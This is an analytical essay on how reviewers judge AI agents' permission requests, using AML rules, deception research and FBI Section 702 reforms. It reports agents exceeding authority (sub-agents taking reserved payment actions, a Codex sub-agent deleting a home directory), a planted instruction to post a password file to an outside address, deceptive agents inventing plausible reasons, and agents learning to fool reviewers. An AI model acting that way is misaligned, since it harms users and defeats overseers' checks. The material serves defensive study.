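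The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which sets common standards for US bank examiners, publishes *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing "Red Flags"*. One flag is a new business customer's reluctance to give "complete information about the nature and purpose of its business". Another is a trust or shell company that is "reluctant to provide information on controlling parties and underlying beneficiaries". The list also includes shell company payments that "have no stated purpose", and transfers that omit "the person on whose behalf the transaction is conducted" when a bank would expect that information.

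Unexplained delegation can be suspicious. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, includes "unexplained use of powers of attorney or other delegation processes" in its *Indicators of concealed beneficial ownership*.

A bank that sees a red flag should look more closely for a reasonable business or legal purpose. The FFIEC stresses that a red flag alone is not evidence of a crime. It wants managers to focus on reporting suspicious activity rather than on deciding whether a crime took place.

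Banks also have to ask some of these questions when nothing looks wrong. Under a 2024 EU regulation that applies from July 2027, a firm must understand the purpose and intended nature of a business relationship before entering into it. Where necessary, it must also find out the economic rationale, where the money comes from and where it is going. US banks used to have to identify a company's beneficial owners every time it opened an account. In February 2026, the Treasury's FinCEN limited this to the first account, cases where new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and whatever else the bank's own risk procedures require.

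These lists show that regulators consider an unclear beneficiary worth asking about, but they do not include figures on how often honest customers raise the same flags. Most of the wording describes how customers respond to questions, such as being reluctant, evasive or unable to explain. Silence counts mainly where the bank would expect an answer. So an agent that leaves out the beneficiary because the form has no place for one has done nothing suspicious. It is more worrying if a reviewer asks whom the access is for and the agent can only answer "the organisation". Even then, the agent may not know who benefits, whereas a customer hiding a beneficial owner usually knows who the owner is.

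### When an agent's beneficiary is no longer obvious

When one user works with one agent, naming the user in every request would add clutter. FinCEN's approach, which is to establish the beneficiary at the start and ask again if something casts doubt on the answer, would suit a long session with an agent.

Identifying who benefits is harder when an agent delegates. A main agent, or orchestrator, may divide a task among sub-agents and instruct each one. Anthropic explains that inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the sub-agent, or a monitor watching only that sub-agent, checks whether "the user" asked for an action, the action will appear fully authorised even if it originated with the orchestrator.

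When an orchestrator delegates a task, Claude Code's automatic check reviews the instruction while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice, and can block it. The check runs again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it. This second check covers everything the sub-agent did, but can only attach a warning to the results.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 simulated office tasks, with no attacker involved, to test how much gets lost in delegation. In one task, the user wants the agents to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch for authorisation, but to issue nothing until the user approves. The agents also have a tool that issues payments, so they could easily issue them before the user approves.

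On average across five models, an agent working alone took an action the user had reserved in 0.4% of tasks. The rate was 11.7% when supervisor agents divided the work among others, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Groups of agents without a supervisor had a rate of 0.7%, so the number of agents alone does not seem to be the problem. In more than 70% of the cases where the user's restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff, when one agent restated the task for another.

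A careful sub-agent can hide the loss of a restriction. In teams made up only of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the restriction had weakened or vanished in 44.7% of runs, yet supervised teams took a reserved action in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led teams of the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, supervised teams took one in 24.9% of tasks. A company that tested only all-Sol teams would have had little warning of this higher rate.

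Xu and colleagues measured whether restrictions survived delegation, but not whether the beneficiary's name did. Still, an agent that drops "issue nothing until I approve" from its summary could just as easily drop "for the finance team". Their tasks were synthetic and did not include coding, but they cite a real case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

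Credentials, like instructions, can fail to show whom an agent is acting for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a sub-agent that calls a tool with a credential identifying the software it runs in but not the user. The tool can confirm that the call comes from an approved system, but not whose task it is. Another agent may then treat the request as legitimate because it came from inside the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as particularly prone to this error because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

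An agent that serves several users may have access to data that some of them are not allowed to see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no right to see them, but the agent's own account can open the database. If the agent's request identifies the employee, the database can apply that person's permissions. Naming a more senior beneficiary should not get around those permissions. An employee who asks for the salaries "for the finance director" still has no right to them unless the director confirms the request and the company allows the employee to collect them.

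Planted instructions can change who benefits from an agent's access without the agent detecting it. Anthropic describes a file containing an instruction to post the project's settings file, which often holds passwords, to a web address "for validation". An agent that obeys may treat this as part of its work for the user, but the access benefits whoever planted the instruction.

### What a name can do if the agent is compromised

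Naming the user as the beneficiary proves very little, because an agent under an attacker's influence may still name its user. The agent in Anthropic's example would not even have to lie, because it could mistake the planted instruction for part of its task. A reviewer should not trust a request more just because it names the right person.

Naming a beneficiary is more useful when the reviewer can compare the name with something the agent did not write. "For my user" does not fit well with sending passwords to an unfamiliar address. Anthropic's check would block that upload even if the agent named no beneficiary, because the upload does not match what the user asked for. In less obvious cases, such as a request to send customer records to an outside accountant, a named beneficiary gives the reviewer another claim to check. An attacker can still avoid a mismatch by choosing an action that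 plausibly helps the user.

The reviewer can also contact the beneficiary, as long as the agent does not control the channel. This could prevent unnecessary refusals as well as bad approvals. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent tries to rent a flat for its user. The letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor ends the transaction. This protects the data, but the user loses the holding deposit, and someone should at least have asked them first whether the trade-off was worth it.

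A name also helps establish who is responsible. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and an explicit purpose, and logging the user on whose behalf it acts. Otherwise, it warns, investigators may have a record of every tool call but be unable to tell who authorised it. The owner and the beneficiary are often different people. An IT manager might own an agent for years and answer for its mistakes, while the beneficiary changes from one request to the next.

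Naming who benefits from the access does not limit what an agent can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that some access tokens can record a whole chain of parties acting for one another, but that recording the chain does not reduce the authority passed along it.

The beneficiary's name is also more reliable if it does not depend on agents repeating it accurately. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of preserving the user's restrictions. In the first, a separate component checked every action against a policy drawn from the user's original request. This reduced violations in every model configuration and blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the tasks required. In the second, agents passed the policy down the chain and could tighten but not loosen it. This eliminated violations but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, because agents tightened the policy too much. As in the first method,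 the runtime could presumably keep the name outside the agents' control by recording it at the start and attaching it to later requests.

But not everyone who handles a request needs to see that name. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) argues that a service can often establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Flanagan's example is a traveller whose agent is looking for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If every service along the way received the traveller's name and purpose, someone could piece together a great deal about them. In Nora's case, the benefits office needs her father's name and Paul needs to know whom the letters are for, but the storage company only needs to know that Paul has agreed.

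## When a vague reason counts as evidence

How much a vague reason should count against a permission request depends on how much more common vague reasons are in bad requests than in good ones. Here, a bad request is one that would take the agent beyond what its principal authorised. The likelihood ratio is the share of bad requests with vague reasons divided by the share of good requests with them. If 60% of bad requests and 10% of good ones had vague reasons, the ratio would be 6. If the ratio were 1, vagueness would be useless as a warning sign.

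A reviewer also needs to know the base rate, the share of all requests that are bad. If bad requests are rare enough, even a sign with a high likelihood ratio will mostly flag good ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers but is also positive for 10% of healthy women, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. Screening 1,000 women will produce 8 true positives and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Even doctors sometimes estimate this share at 80%, confusing it with the share of cancers that the test detects.

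Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies the same arithmetic to tools that predict which defendants will be arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial. If π is the base rate and LR the likelihood ratio, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

The calculation is easier with odds, because you multiply them by the likelihood ratio. For the mammogram, odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99. With a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a ratio of 33 to be right a quarter of the time and 99 to be right half the time. Pollanen puts the ratio for current pretrial tools between roughly 2 and 6.

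A warning sign can be useful even if it is usually wrong. For example, doctors follow up a positive mammogram with further tests rather than operating on that result alone.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for treating vagueness as a warning sign has four premises:

1. A request that arises from a real task can usually cite that task.
2. A request that overreaches can do so less often.
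3. A reviewer can measure vagueness reliably.
4. The false alarms are affordable.

An agent that is still looking for a fault can at least say which fault it is looking for, so exploratory work is not a real counterexample to the first premise. Boilerplate is more of a problem. An agent with a good task may write "needed to complete the task" every time because its instructions don't ask for more. This makes more of the good requests vague and lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1. The reviewer can address this by asking once for a specific purpose. An agent with a real task can usually supply one, so a second vague answer should be stronger evidence than the first.

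The second premise is the weakest. An agent that overreaches may have no authorised task to cite. It can then be vague, give a false reason or give none. Experiments suggest that people with something to hide often choose to be vague. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, had pairs of people decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Only one of them, the leader, knew its value. When the value was middling, the pair did best if both contributed, but a partner who knew the value would gain by letting the leader contribute alone, so the leader had a motive to hide it. Leaders who were allowed to be vague sent vague or blank messages in 40% of these rounds, about twice the 19% in rounds where the value was high. They were also vague in 33% of rounds where the project was worthless, although they had nothing to gain from hiding that, so some of the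 vagueness was probably habit or indifference.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) explains why a reader should be sceptical of vague statements. In the experiment, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess as high as possible. Senders could be vague but could not lie, so someone with a 2 would typically say that the number was between 2 and 5. A sceptical receiver should guess 2, since anyone with a higher number would have said so. The researchers classed 57% of receivers as sophisticated, while the rest often guessed the middle of the range. Similarly, a sceptical reviewer of permission requests would assume that an agent giving a vague purpose intends the least welcome use it covers. But this inference is much less secure than in the experiment, because an agent can lie.

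Overeager agents pose a serious problem for the second premise. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a program's tests to pass, and the agent requests permission to delete a shared database "because its outdated customer records make the billing test fail". The reason is precise, sincere and possibly correct, but the user never authorised the deletion. A deceptive agent can give an equally precise reason by inventing the details. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model strategically hiding its intent may still produce a request that looks benign.

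A check for vagueness will miss both of these requests. The reviewer can catch the overeager agent by comparing its stated purpose with the user's instructions, and may catch the deceptive one by checking the details. The premise requires only that some overreaching agents have no specific purpose to give, such as one that asks for a wide role in case it proves useful. The likelihood ratio depends on what share of bad requests come from such agents, which is unknown.

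Measurement errors weaken the sign further. Two reviewers may disagree about whether "to fix the deployment" is vague, and either may mistake a long reason for a specific one. Suppose 60% of bad requests and 10% of good ones are actually vague, but a reviewer mislabels one reason in ten. The reviewer will then call 58% of bad requests and 18% of good ones vague, so the ratio drops from 6 to about 3. A narrower question, such as whether the stated purpose excludes the most harmful use of the permission, should reduce the errors. A company can test whether the narrower question helps by having two people label the same requests separately.

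False alarms do harm beyond the time they take. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how security teams handle alerts, describes how analysts who receive too many alerts leave some uninvestigated and judge the others less accurately as a shift goes on. It cites Axelsson's finding that even a very accurate detector produces an unacceptable number of false alarms when real attacks are rare. Whether a reviewer can tolerate the false alarms depends on how many there are and what happens after each one.

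### An example with 720 requests

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios vary by use and settings.

In this example, the 7 denied requests count as bad and the other 713 as good. This is a simplification, because some denied requests may have been harmless, and some approved ones may have been bad, since the reviewing model missed nearly 10% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. The example also assumes that 60% of the bad requests and 10% of the good ones had vague reasons. These percentages are invented, as OpenAI published no such figures.

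A reviewer who flagged every vague reason would flag about 76 requests, of which about 4 would be bad. That is 5.6% of the flagged requests, nearly six times the base rate of 1%, but it still means about 17 false alarms for every bad request caught. For half the flags to be correct, a vague reason would need a likelihood ratio of 102.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If 5% of the 720 requests were bad, 24% of the requests with vague reasons would be bad. Vague reasons would therefore be a much more useful warning sign at a company whose agents often overreach.

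A second sign can help, such as a request for much broader permission than the task seems to need. Suppose 50% of bad requests and 5% of good ones are this broad, and that within each group, vague requests are as likely to be broad as the others. The table gives expected averages, so it includes fractions of a request.

| What the reviewer flags | Bad requests flagged, of 7 | Good requests flagged, of 713 | Share of flagged requests that are bad |
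|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reason | 4.2 | 71.3 | 5.6% |
| Broad permission | 3.5 | 35.7 | 8.9% |
| Either sign | 5.6 | 103.4 | 5.1% |
| Both signs | 2.1 | 3.6 | 37% |

Requiring both signs leaves the reviewer only about 6 requests to investigate, and 37% of them are bad. But about 5 of the 7 bad requests go unflagged. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in general. As a system requires more signs, its flags become more reliable, but it eventually flags almost nobody.

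Assuming that the two signs are independent also overstates how strong they are as evidence together. The same wording is vaguer when the permission is broader, so broad requests will tend to have vague reasons even when they are good. If a fifth of the good requests with vague reasons were also broad, only 13% of the requests with both signs would be bad.

With figures like these, a vague reason should lead the reviewer to ask the agent for a specific purpose. Asking 76 times in 10,000 actions takes little effort, particularly if a model asks. Refusing all 76 requests would block about 71 good ones to stop 4 bad ones, and users might respond by turning the review off. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustration with approvals already leads some users to switch to a mode without a sandbox. A request with both signs could reasonably wait for a person to review it.

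The reviewer should also stay careful when the reason is specific. In the example, about 3 of the 7 bad requests have specific reasons, and a specific reason lowers the chance that a request is bad only from 1% to 0.4%.

Whether a detector's false alarms are tolerable can depend on what happens after each flag. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a detector, tested on real agent behaviour, that caught 31 of 38 tool calls in which an agent leaked information. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, and only 24% of its flags were real leaks. That might be tolerable if each flag sent one call to a reviewer, but a rule that halted the agent at every flag would have interrupted 59% of episodes. A stricter setting flagged 0.1% of calls in the refusing episodes but caught 21% of the leaks.

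### Detail as a sign of honesty in people

Psychologists have tested a similar sign in people. Truth tellers typically give more detail than liars, and Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, describe total detail as the most diagnostic of the verbal signs researchers often examine.

People rarely make good use of vagueness when judging honesty. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies in which people judged honest and deceptive accounts. Many of the accounts came from students describing what they had just done on campus. Some told the truth, while others had just staged the theft of an exam and pretended to have had an ordinary day. In two of the studies, with 338 judges, those who could use any clue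 they liked were right 50–52% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who rated only how detailed an account was, without being asked whether it was true, reached 65–67% accuracy, and those who rated only how easily someone could check it reached 69–70%.

The best result came from live interviews. Four interviewers rated 44 people's accounts for detail from 0 to 10 and believed everyone who scored at least 6. This rule correctly classified 91% of the truthful accounts and 67% of the deceptive ones. Low detail was therefore about seven times as common among the liars as among the truth-tellers, which is close to the ratio of 6 in the example above. An overall accuracy of 67% corresponds to a ratio of only about 2 if the judges are equally good at recognising lies and truths.

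Later tests were less encouraging. In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) repeated the comparison between judging by detail alone and judging by four signs, with 549 participants. Detail alone did better when judges had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict (67% against 64.2%), but not when they had no rule (62.4%). In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found that the truthful stories in a new set scored only 0.30 standard deviations higher for detail than the deceptive ones, against 0.97 in one of the 2023 studies.

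Liars want to sound convincing but do not want to be caught, so they tend to avoid details that an investigator could check, such as a named witness or a card payment. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the verifiability approach, which counts these checkable details. In their study *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014), 38 people wrote true or false accounts of what they had done during a recent half-hour. The liars gave fewer checkable details but just as many uncheckable ones. Counting the checkable details classified 79% of the accounts correctly, compared with 63% for counting all details.

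The average effect across studies is smaller. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, combined 20 comparisons covering 1,532 people and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more of them than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time.

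### Why language models may be different

These results may not apply to agents. A person who remembers an event can recall its details, whereas a liar has to invent them, keep them consistent and worry about being caught. A language model can invent a plausible file name, deadline or colleague as easily as it can write "to complete the task". In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a language model made lies pass as truth to an automated lie detector 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people.

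The statements studied also differ from an agent's reasons. Verschuere and colleagues caution that they tested memories of events, with truth tellers who were willing and able to give specifics. An agent's reason is usually a sentence about what it plans to do, and an honest agent may have few specifics yet. In addition, the participants who lied did so because the researchers told them to. An overeager agent isn't lying, so a sign of lying isn't obviously relevant to its requests.

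There is some evidence that models become vaguer when they deceive. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had language models play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few players secretly work against the others. The deception was mostly vague or hedged statements, rarely outright falsehoods. But the model was Llama 3.2, which is old and weak by current standards, and the vagueness did not reliably help it win.

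*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a deceptive agent and a truthful one hedged. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a game in which they questioned two agents about a fictional incident, knowing that one of them had permission to deceive. The deceptive agent used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers and the truthful one in 16.6%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Players identified the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 games. A simple statistical model that used hedging, length and punctuation was right 75.6% of the time, but it compared two agents when exactly one was deceptive, whereas a reviewer of a permission request normally has only one agent to judge.

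Hedging is not the same as giving a vague purpose, and GPT-4.1, the model in the game, is old. But the ratio is similar to the one in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' experiment with people, and both are far below 6. If vague reasons had a likelihood ratio of 2 in the Codex example, only about 2% of requests with vague reasons would be bad. That would barely justify a follow-up question, let alone a refusal.

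### When requesters know about the sign

Even a reliable sign may stop working once requesters know that reviewers use it. Kleinberg and colleagues found that people who used detail to tell lies from true statements did no better than chance once a language model had rewritten the lies to pass that test.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If reviewers reject vague requests, and training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, the agent will probably learn to write specific reasons whether or not they are accurate. A developer could quickly produce much the same effect by adding "always give a specific reason" to the agent's instructions.

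Vague reasons can become less useful as a warning sign in two ways. If overreaching agents learn to be specific while honest ones don't change, the likelihood ratio falls. In the example, it would reach 1 if only 10% of bad requests were vague. If all agents learn equally well, the ratio might stay at 6 while vague reasons become rare. If 6% of bad requests and 1% of good ones were vague, a vague reason would be as informative as before, but the reviewer would catch fewer than one of the 7 bad requests on average.

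If agents can no longer give vague reasons, they are likely to replace some of them with false ones. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, leaders with a middling project misstated its value in 72% of rounds when they could send only precise messages, but made precise false claims in 32% when they could also be vague.

However, announcing a test can sometimes make it work better. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and told half of them beforehand that someone would look for checkable details. The warning made it easier to tell the groups apart. Among those warned, truth tellers were ahead on checkable details by 1.14 standard deviations. A warning gives honest people a reason to mention the witness or the receipt, which liars cannot safely do. The effect may be smaller than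 that study suggests. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated the test with 72 people, all of them warned, and found a difference of 0.50 standard deviations.

A vague reason is a useful warning sign only if dishonest agents believe that someone might check the details they give. An agent can invent a support ticket number as easily as it can copy a real one, so a reviewer learns very little from a ticket number without looking it up.

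## What happens when people must give reasons for access

Companies, hospitals and government agencies have long asked employees to justify their access to sensitive systems. Their experience gives some idea of what people write when they must give a reason, and what changes when someone checks it. The best-documented case is the FBI, which in 2019 began requiring staff to give a reason when they searched certain intelligence data for information about Americans.

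### How organisations review access

An employee who needs a customer database typically files a request with a "business justification", which a manager or the system's owner approves or rejects. Organisations also use three other arrangements:

- **Temporary elevation:** An employee receives extra powers for a particular job, and the system withdraws them after a few hours.
- **Break-glass access:** In an emergency, an employee overrides the normal limits and gets in immediately. They usually have to enter a reason, which someone is supposed to review later.
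- **Recertification:** Every few months or once a year, managers go through a list of who has access to what, and confirm or remove each permission.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out widely used requirements in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. Organisations must approve requests for new accounts, consider the system's intended use when granting access, and review accounts periodically. Their logs must record what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who was involved, but need not record why. NIST does ask for a documented rationale for some sensitive arrangements, such as running privileged commands remotely, but this goes in the system's security plan and covers the arrangement as a whole. An organisation could therefore meet these requirements without knowing why an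 employee opened a particular file.

Recertification should catch permissions that people no longer need, but it is easy to do badly. *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) draws on interviews with people who do this work and identifies difficulties including the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews and human error. Managers also have an incentive to confirm everything, which security staff call rubber-stamping. Removing a permission may stop a colleague from working the next morning, while a manager who confirms them all will probably never hear about it. The original business justification could help a manager decide, but not if it is as vague as "needed for role", which will look as true in five years as it did on the first day.

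### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals rely on break-glass access because a locked record can endanger a patient. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians need to be able to bypass them in an emergency.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital records system and found that staff used such overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Staff had to give a reason each time, but many of the reasons were predefined or uninformative, and the log was so large that auditing it for misuse was infeasible. The informative reasons were still useful because they showed where the ordinary permissions did not fit the work. A hospital that sees the same good reason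 hundreds of times can change its rules so that staff no longer need the override.

Later researchers tried to work out the reason for access without asking for it. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre pointed out that a hospital's database often explains why someone opened a record. For example, if Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he looked at her file. Their software searched for such connections in data from the University of Michigan Health System and could explain over 94% of the accesses in the log.

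Unlike a typed reason, this takes none of the clinician's time, and a snooping clinician cannot produce an explanation just by typing one. But an appointment shows only that a doctor was scheduled to see the patient, not that the doctor opened the file for that purpose. An access that the software cannot explain may also be innocent, for example when a colleague gives informal advice. Asking for a typed reason only when the software finds no explanation would leave auditors with far fewer reasons to read.

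### The FBI starts asking for reasons

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without an individual court order. The FBI receives a small part of this collection and can search it using an American's name, phone number or email address. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026 (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026), but the surveillance court had already renewed the programme, so it can continue until March 2027 (The American Prospect, 2026).

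The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) gives the fullest account of these searches. Anyone running one must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. A permission request with a stated purpose, evidence for it and a narrow scope would meet much the same standard.

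In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the FBI's procedures each year, found that FBI staff had run large numbers of unjustified searches of raw data. It ruled that the procedures, as the FBI applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The other three agencies with access to the data already made their staff explain in writing why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence. The court thought that written reasons would help outside lawyers review the FBI's searches and make staff consider the standard before they looked at the results. The government appealed and lost. According to Lawfare, the appeals court ruled only on the FBI's failure to keep proper records of search terms, not on whether it had adequately documented its reasons.

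From 2019, users of the FBI's systems who searched for an American had to enter a reason before they could see Section 702 content. They could write their own reason or choose one from a list, such as that the person was the subject of an investigation.

Serious violations continued. In 2020 and 2021, staff searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The donor searches were batch jobs, in which a single reason covers every name. An internal FBI audit of 2,159 searches from April 2020 to March 2021 found that 18% failed the standard, although the sample included searches of data collected under other parts of the surveillance law.

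In September 2021 the court said it was "questionable how effectively" choosing from a list produced a written statement of facts. The reasons on the list gave some information. "Subject of an investigation," for example, excludes most people, but the same phrase could be used for thousands of names and gives no facts about the particular person. A reviewer could not tell from it whether that search was justified.

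Users could also avoid giving a reason, because the system asked for one only if they marked the search as concerning an American. In 2021 DOJ lawyers found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label. In over 90% of them, the user had failed to mark an American's details as such. Most of these errors were probably careless, and many came from large batch jobs. But the FBI later found that one employee had mislabelled a search specifically to see the results without writing a reason.

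### What changed after 2021

In autumn 2021 the FBI abolished the list and required users to explain the factual basis for each search in their own words. In September 2023 it began requiring the explanation before the search ran, because some users had found ways to read the results without entering one. Congress wrote the requirement into law in April 2024. The table lists these changes with the FBI's other main reforms and gives yearly search counts, which run from December to November.

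| Year | Written reason | Other main changes | Reviewed searches that failed the standard | Searches about Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | From a list or in the user's words | Guidance and training from 2019 | 18% in the FBI's audit | 852,894 |
| 2021 | In the user's words from autumn | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in; attorneys approve large batches | 9.4% | 2,964,643 |
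| 2022 | No change | New annual training; senior approval for sensitive searches | 3.1% | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Before the search runs, from September | Penalties for repeated negligence; attorneys approve all batches | Not reported | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Required by law from April | Attorneys approve nearly every search about an American; DOJ audits all that the FBI labels as such | Under 1% in the year from April | 5,518 |

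The 18% comes from a different audit than the later percentages, so the apparent improvement between 2020 and 2021 may not be real. Most of the jump in searches in 2021 came from batch jobs in a single investigation, into foreign hackers targeting US infrastructure. If one name in a batch belongs to an American, the FBI counts every name in it, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The same report lists 7,413 searches for 2025, a modest rise.

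### How much the written reason contributed

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that requiring a written reason had probably helped by making staff think through the standard before each search, but that nobody could say precisely how much. The order of events allows a rough estimate of the effect.

Most of the fall in searches after 2021 seems to have come from the opt-in setting. Until then, staff who searched the FBI's other records also searched the Section 702 data by default, often without realising it. The surveillance court compared two three-month periods in 2021 and found no other apparent explanation for the drop between them. The setting must also have lowered the failure rate, because it removed accidental searches, which nearly always fail for lack of specific facts to justify them. Better reasons therefore can't explain the whole drop in that rate from 9.4% to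 3.1%.

The FBI's batch jobs show the difference between requiring a reason and having someone read it before the searches run. Between 2019 and 2021, when the FBI already required a reason for searches about Americans, batch jobs produced tens of thousands of searches that broke the rules. Since September 2023, when attorneys began approving every batch, DOJ has found only two searches in batch jobs that failed the standard. Part of the drop is because staff run fewer batches, with 51 in the spring of 2022 and 5 in the spring of 2025. But an attorney who rejects one bad batch can prevent thousands of bad searches.

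The FBI already required staff to explain searches in their own words before the later improvement, from 3.1% to under 1%. The bigger changes in that period were penalties, attorney approval and a complete audit, although staff may also have become better at applying the standard with practice.

DOJ's audit of the first year under the new law covered 9,089 searches labelled as concerning Americans. It found 127 that broke the rules in some way, of which 68 failed the three-part standard:

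- 37 contained typing errors
- 13 were broader than they should have been, mostly because the user left out a filter that an attorney had approved
- 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search

A written reason does little about the first two kinds of failure. An employee can have a good reason for searching for one person, then mistype the address and search for another. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the reason with what the employee did.

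Another three searches met the standard but had an inadequate written explanation. In all three, the user cited a possible threat to life, which let them skip the attorney's approval. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people write better reasons when someone will read them before granting access.

The written reason was more clearly useful to the auditors. DOJ lawyers often ask about a search weeks or months later, and without a note the employee may not remember why they ran it. Since June 2023, at least one field office has required reasons and attorney approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those about foreigners. Its attorneys did not find the work unreasonable, and its agents liked having a record that could protect them later.

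However, the FBI's records cannot show whether vague reasons are a warning sign, because the FBI does not track the requests it refuses. Paul Abbate, a former deputy director who had to approve the most sensitive searches, said he had refused several, and another witness remembered two or three, but nobody can compare the reasons in refused requests with those in approved ones. An organisation that wanted to calculate a likelihood ratio for vague reasons would need to keep the reasons from both.

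Since January 2025, the FBI has also recorded something close to the beneficiary of each search about an American by tracking whether the main aim is to protect that person, for example from a foreign hacking attempt. ODNI reports 786 search terms used mainly for protection in the year to November 2025, and 3,934 concerning people who were targets or subjects of an FBI investigation. A search for the same name could serve either purpose, and a reviewer would want to know which.

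### Fewer searches, and some without reasons

A fall in the number of requests does not prove that a rule is working, because the rule may also discourage good requests. Several FBI and DOJ officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were worried staff were not running searches they should run, and might miss a threat. They suggested that paperwork, repeated questions from auditors, and the fear of losing access after a mistake, which some called "FISA jail", were deterring staff. None of the interviewed employees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and no one has analysed the causes. ODNI attributes the lower numbers partly to technical and policy controls and partly to "individual caution".

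The official counts for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. The FBI's main search system had a filter that let users pick a person from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read that person's communications. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so users did not have to give a reason or get an attorney's approval, and the system kept no record. DOJ lawyers noticed the filter in about August 2024, and the FBI switched it off in early 2025. The FBI later restored it with the usual prompts and records.

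DOJ thought most of the unrecorded searches would probably have met the standard, because each one narrowed a search that the user had already run. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* replies that nobody can know this, because the FBI has no record of those searches. The same criticism applies to the government's headline figure, the 98.9% compliance rate in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), which covers only searches that the FBI identified as concerning Americans and DOJ then reviewed. Any rate of this kind leaves out people who gained access by a route that didn't require a reason.

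Just Security argues that a court should approve these searches instead, through a warrant. One of its arguments, about caution, is that an agent whose reason a judge found too weak would merely be refused, whereas an agent who runs a search that auditors later reject may face discipline. Waiting for a warrant would not help in a real emergency, and most of the proposals allow exceptions. But checking a reason before access makes the consequences of an honest mistake much less serious for the person who made it.

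### Whether approvers notice an empty reason

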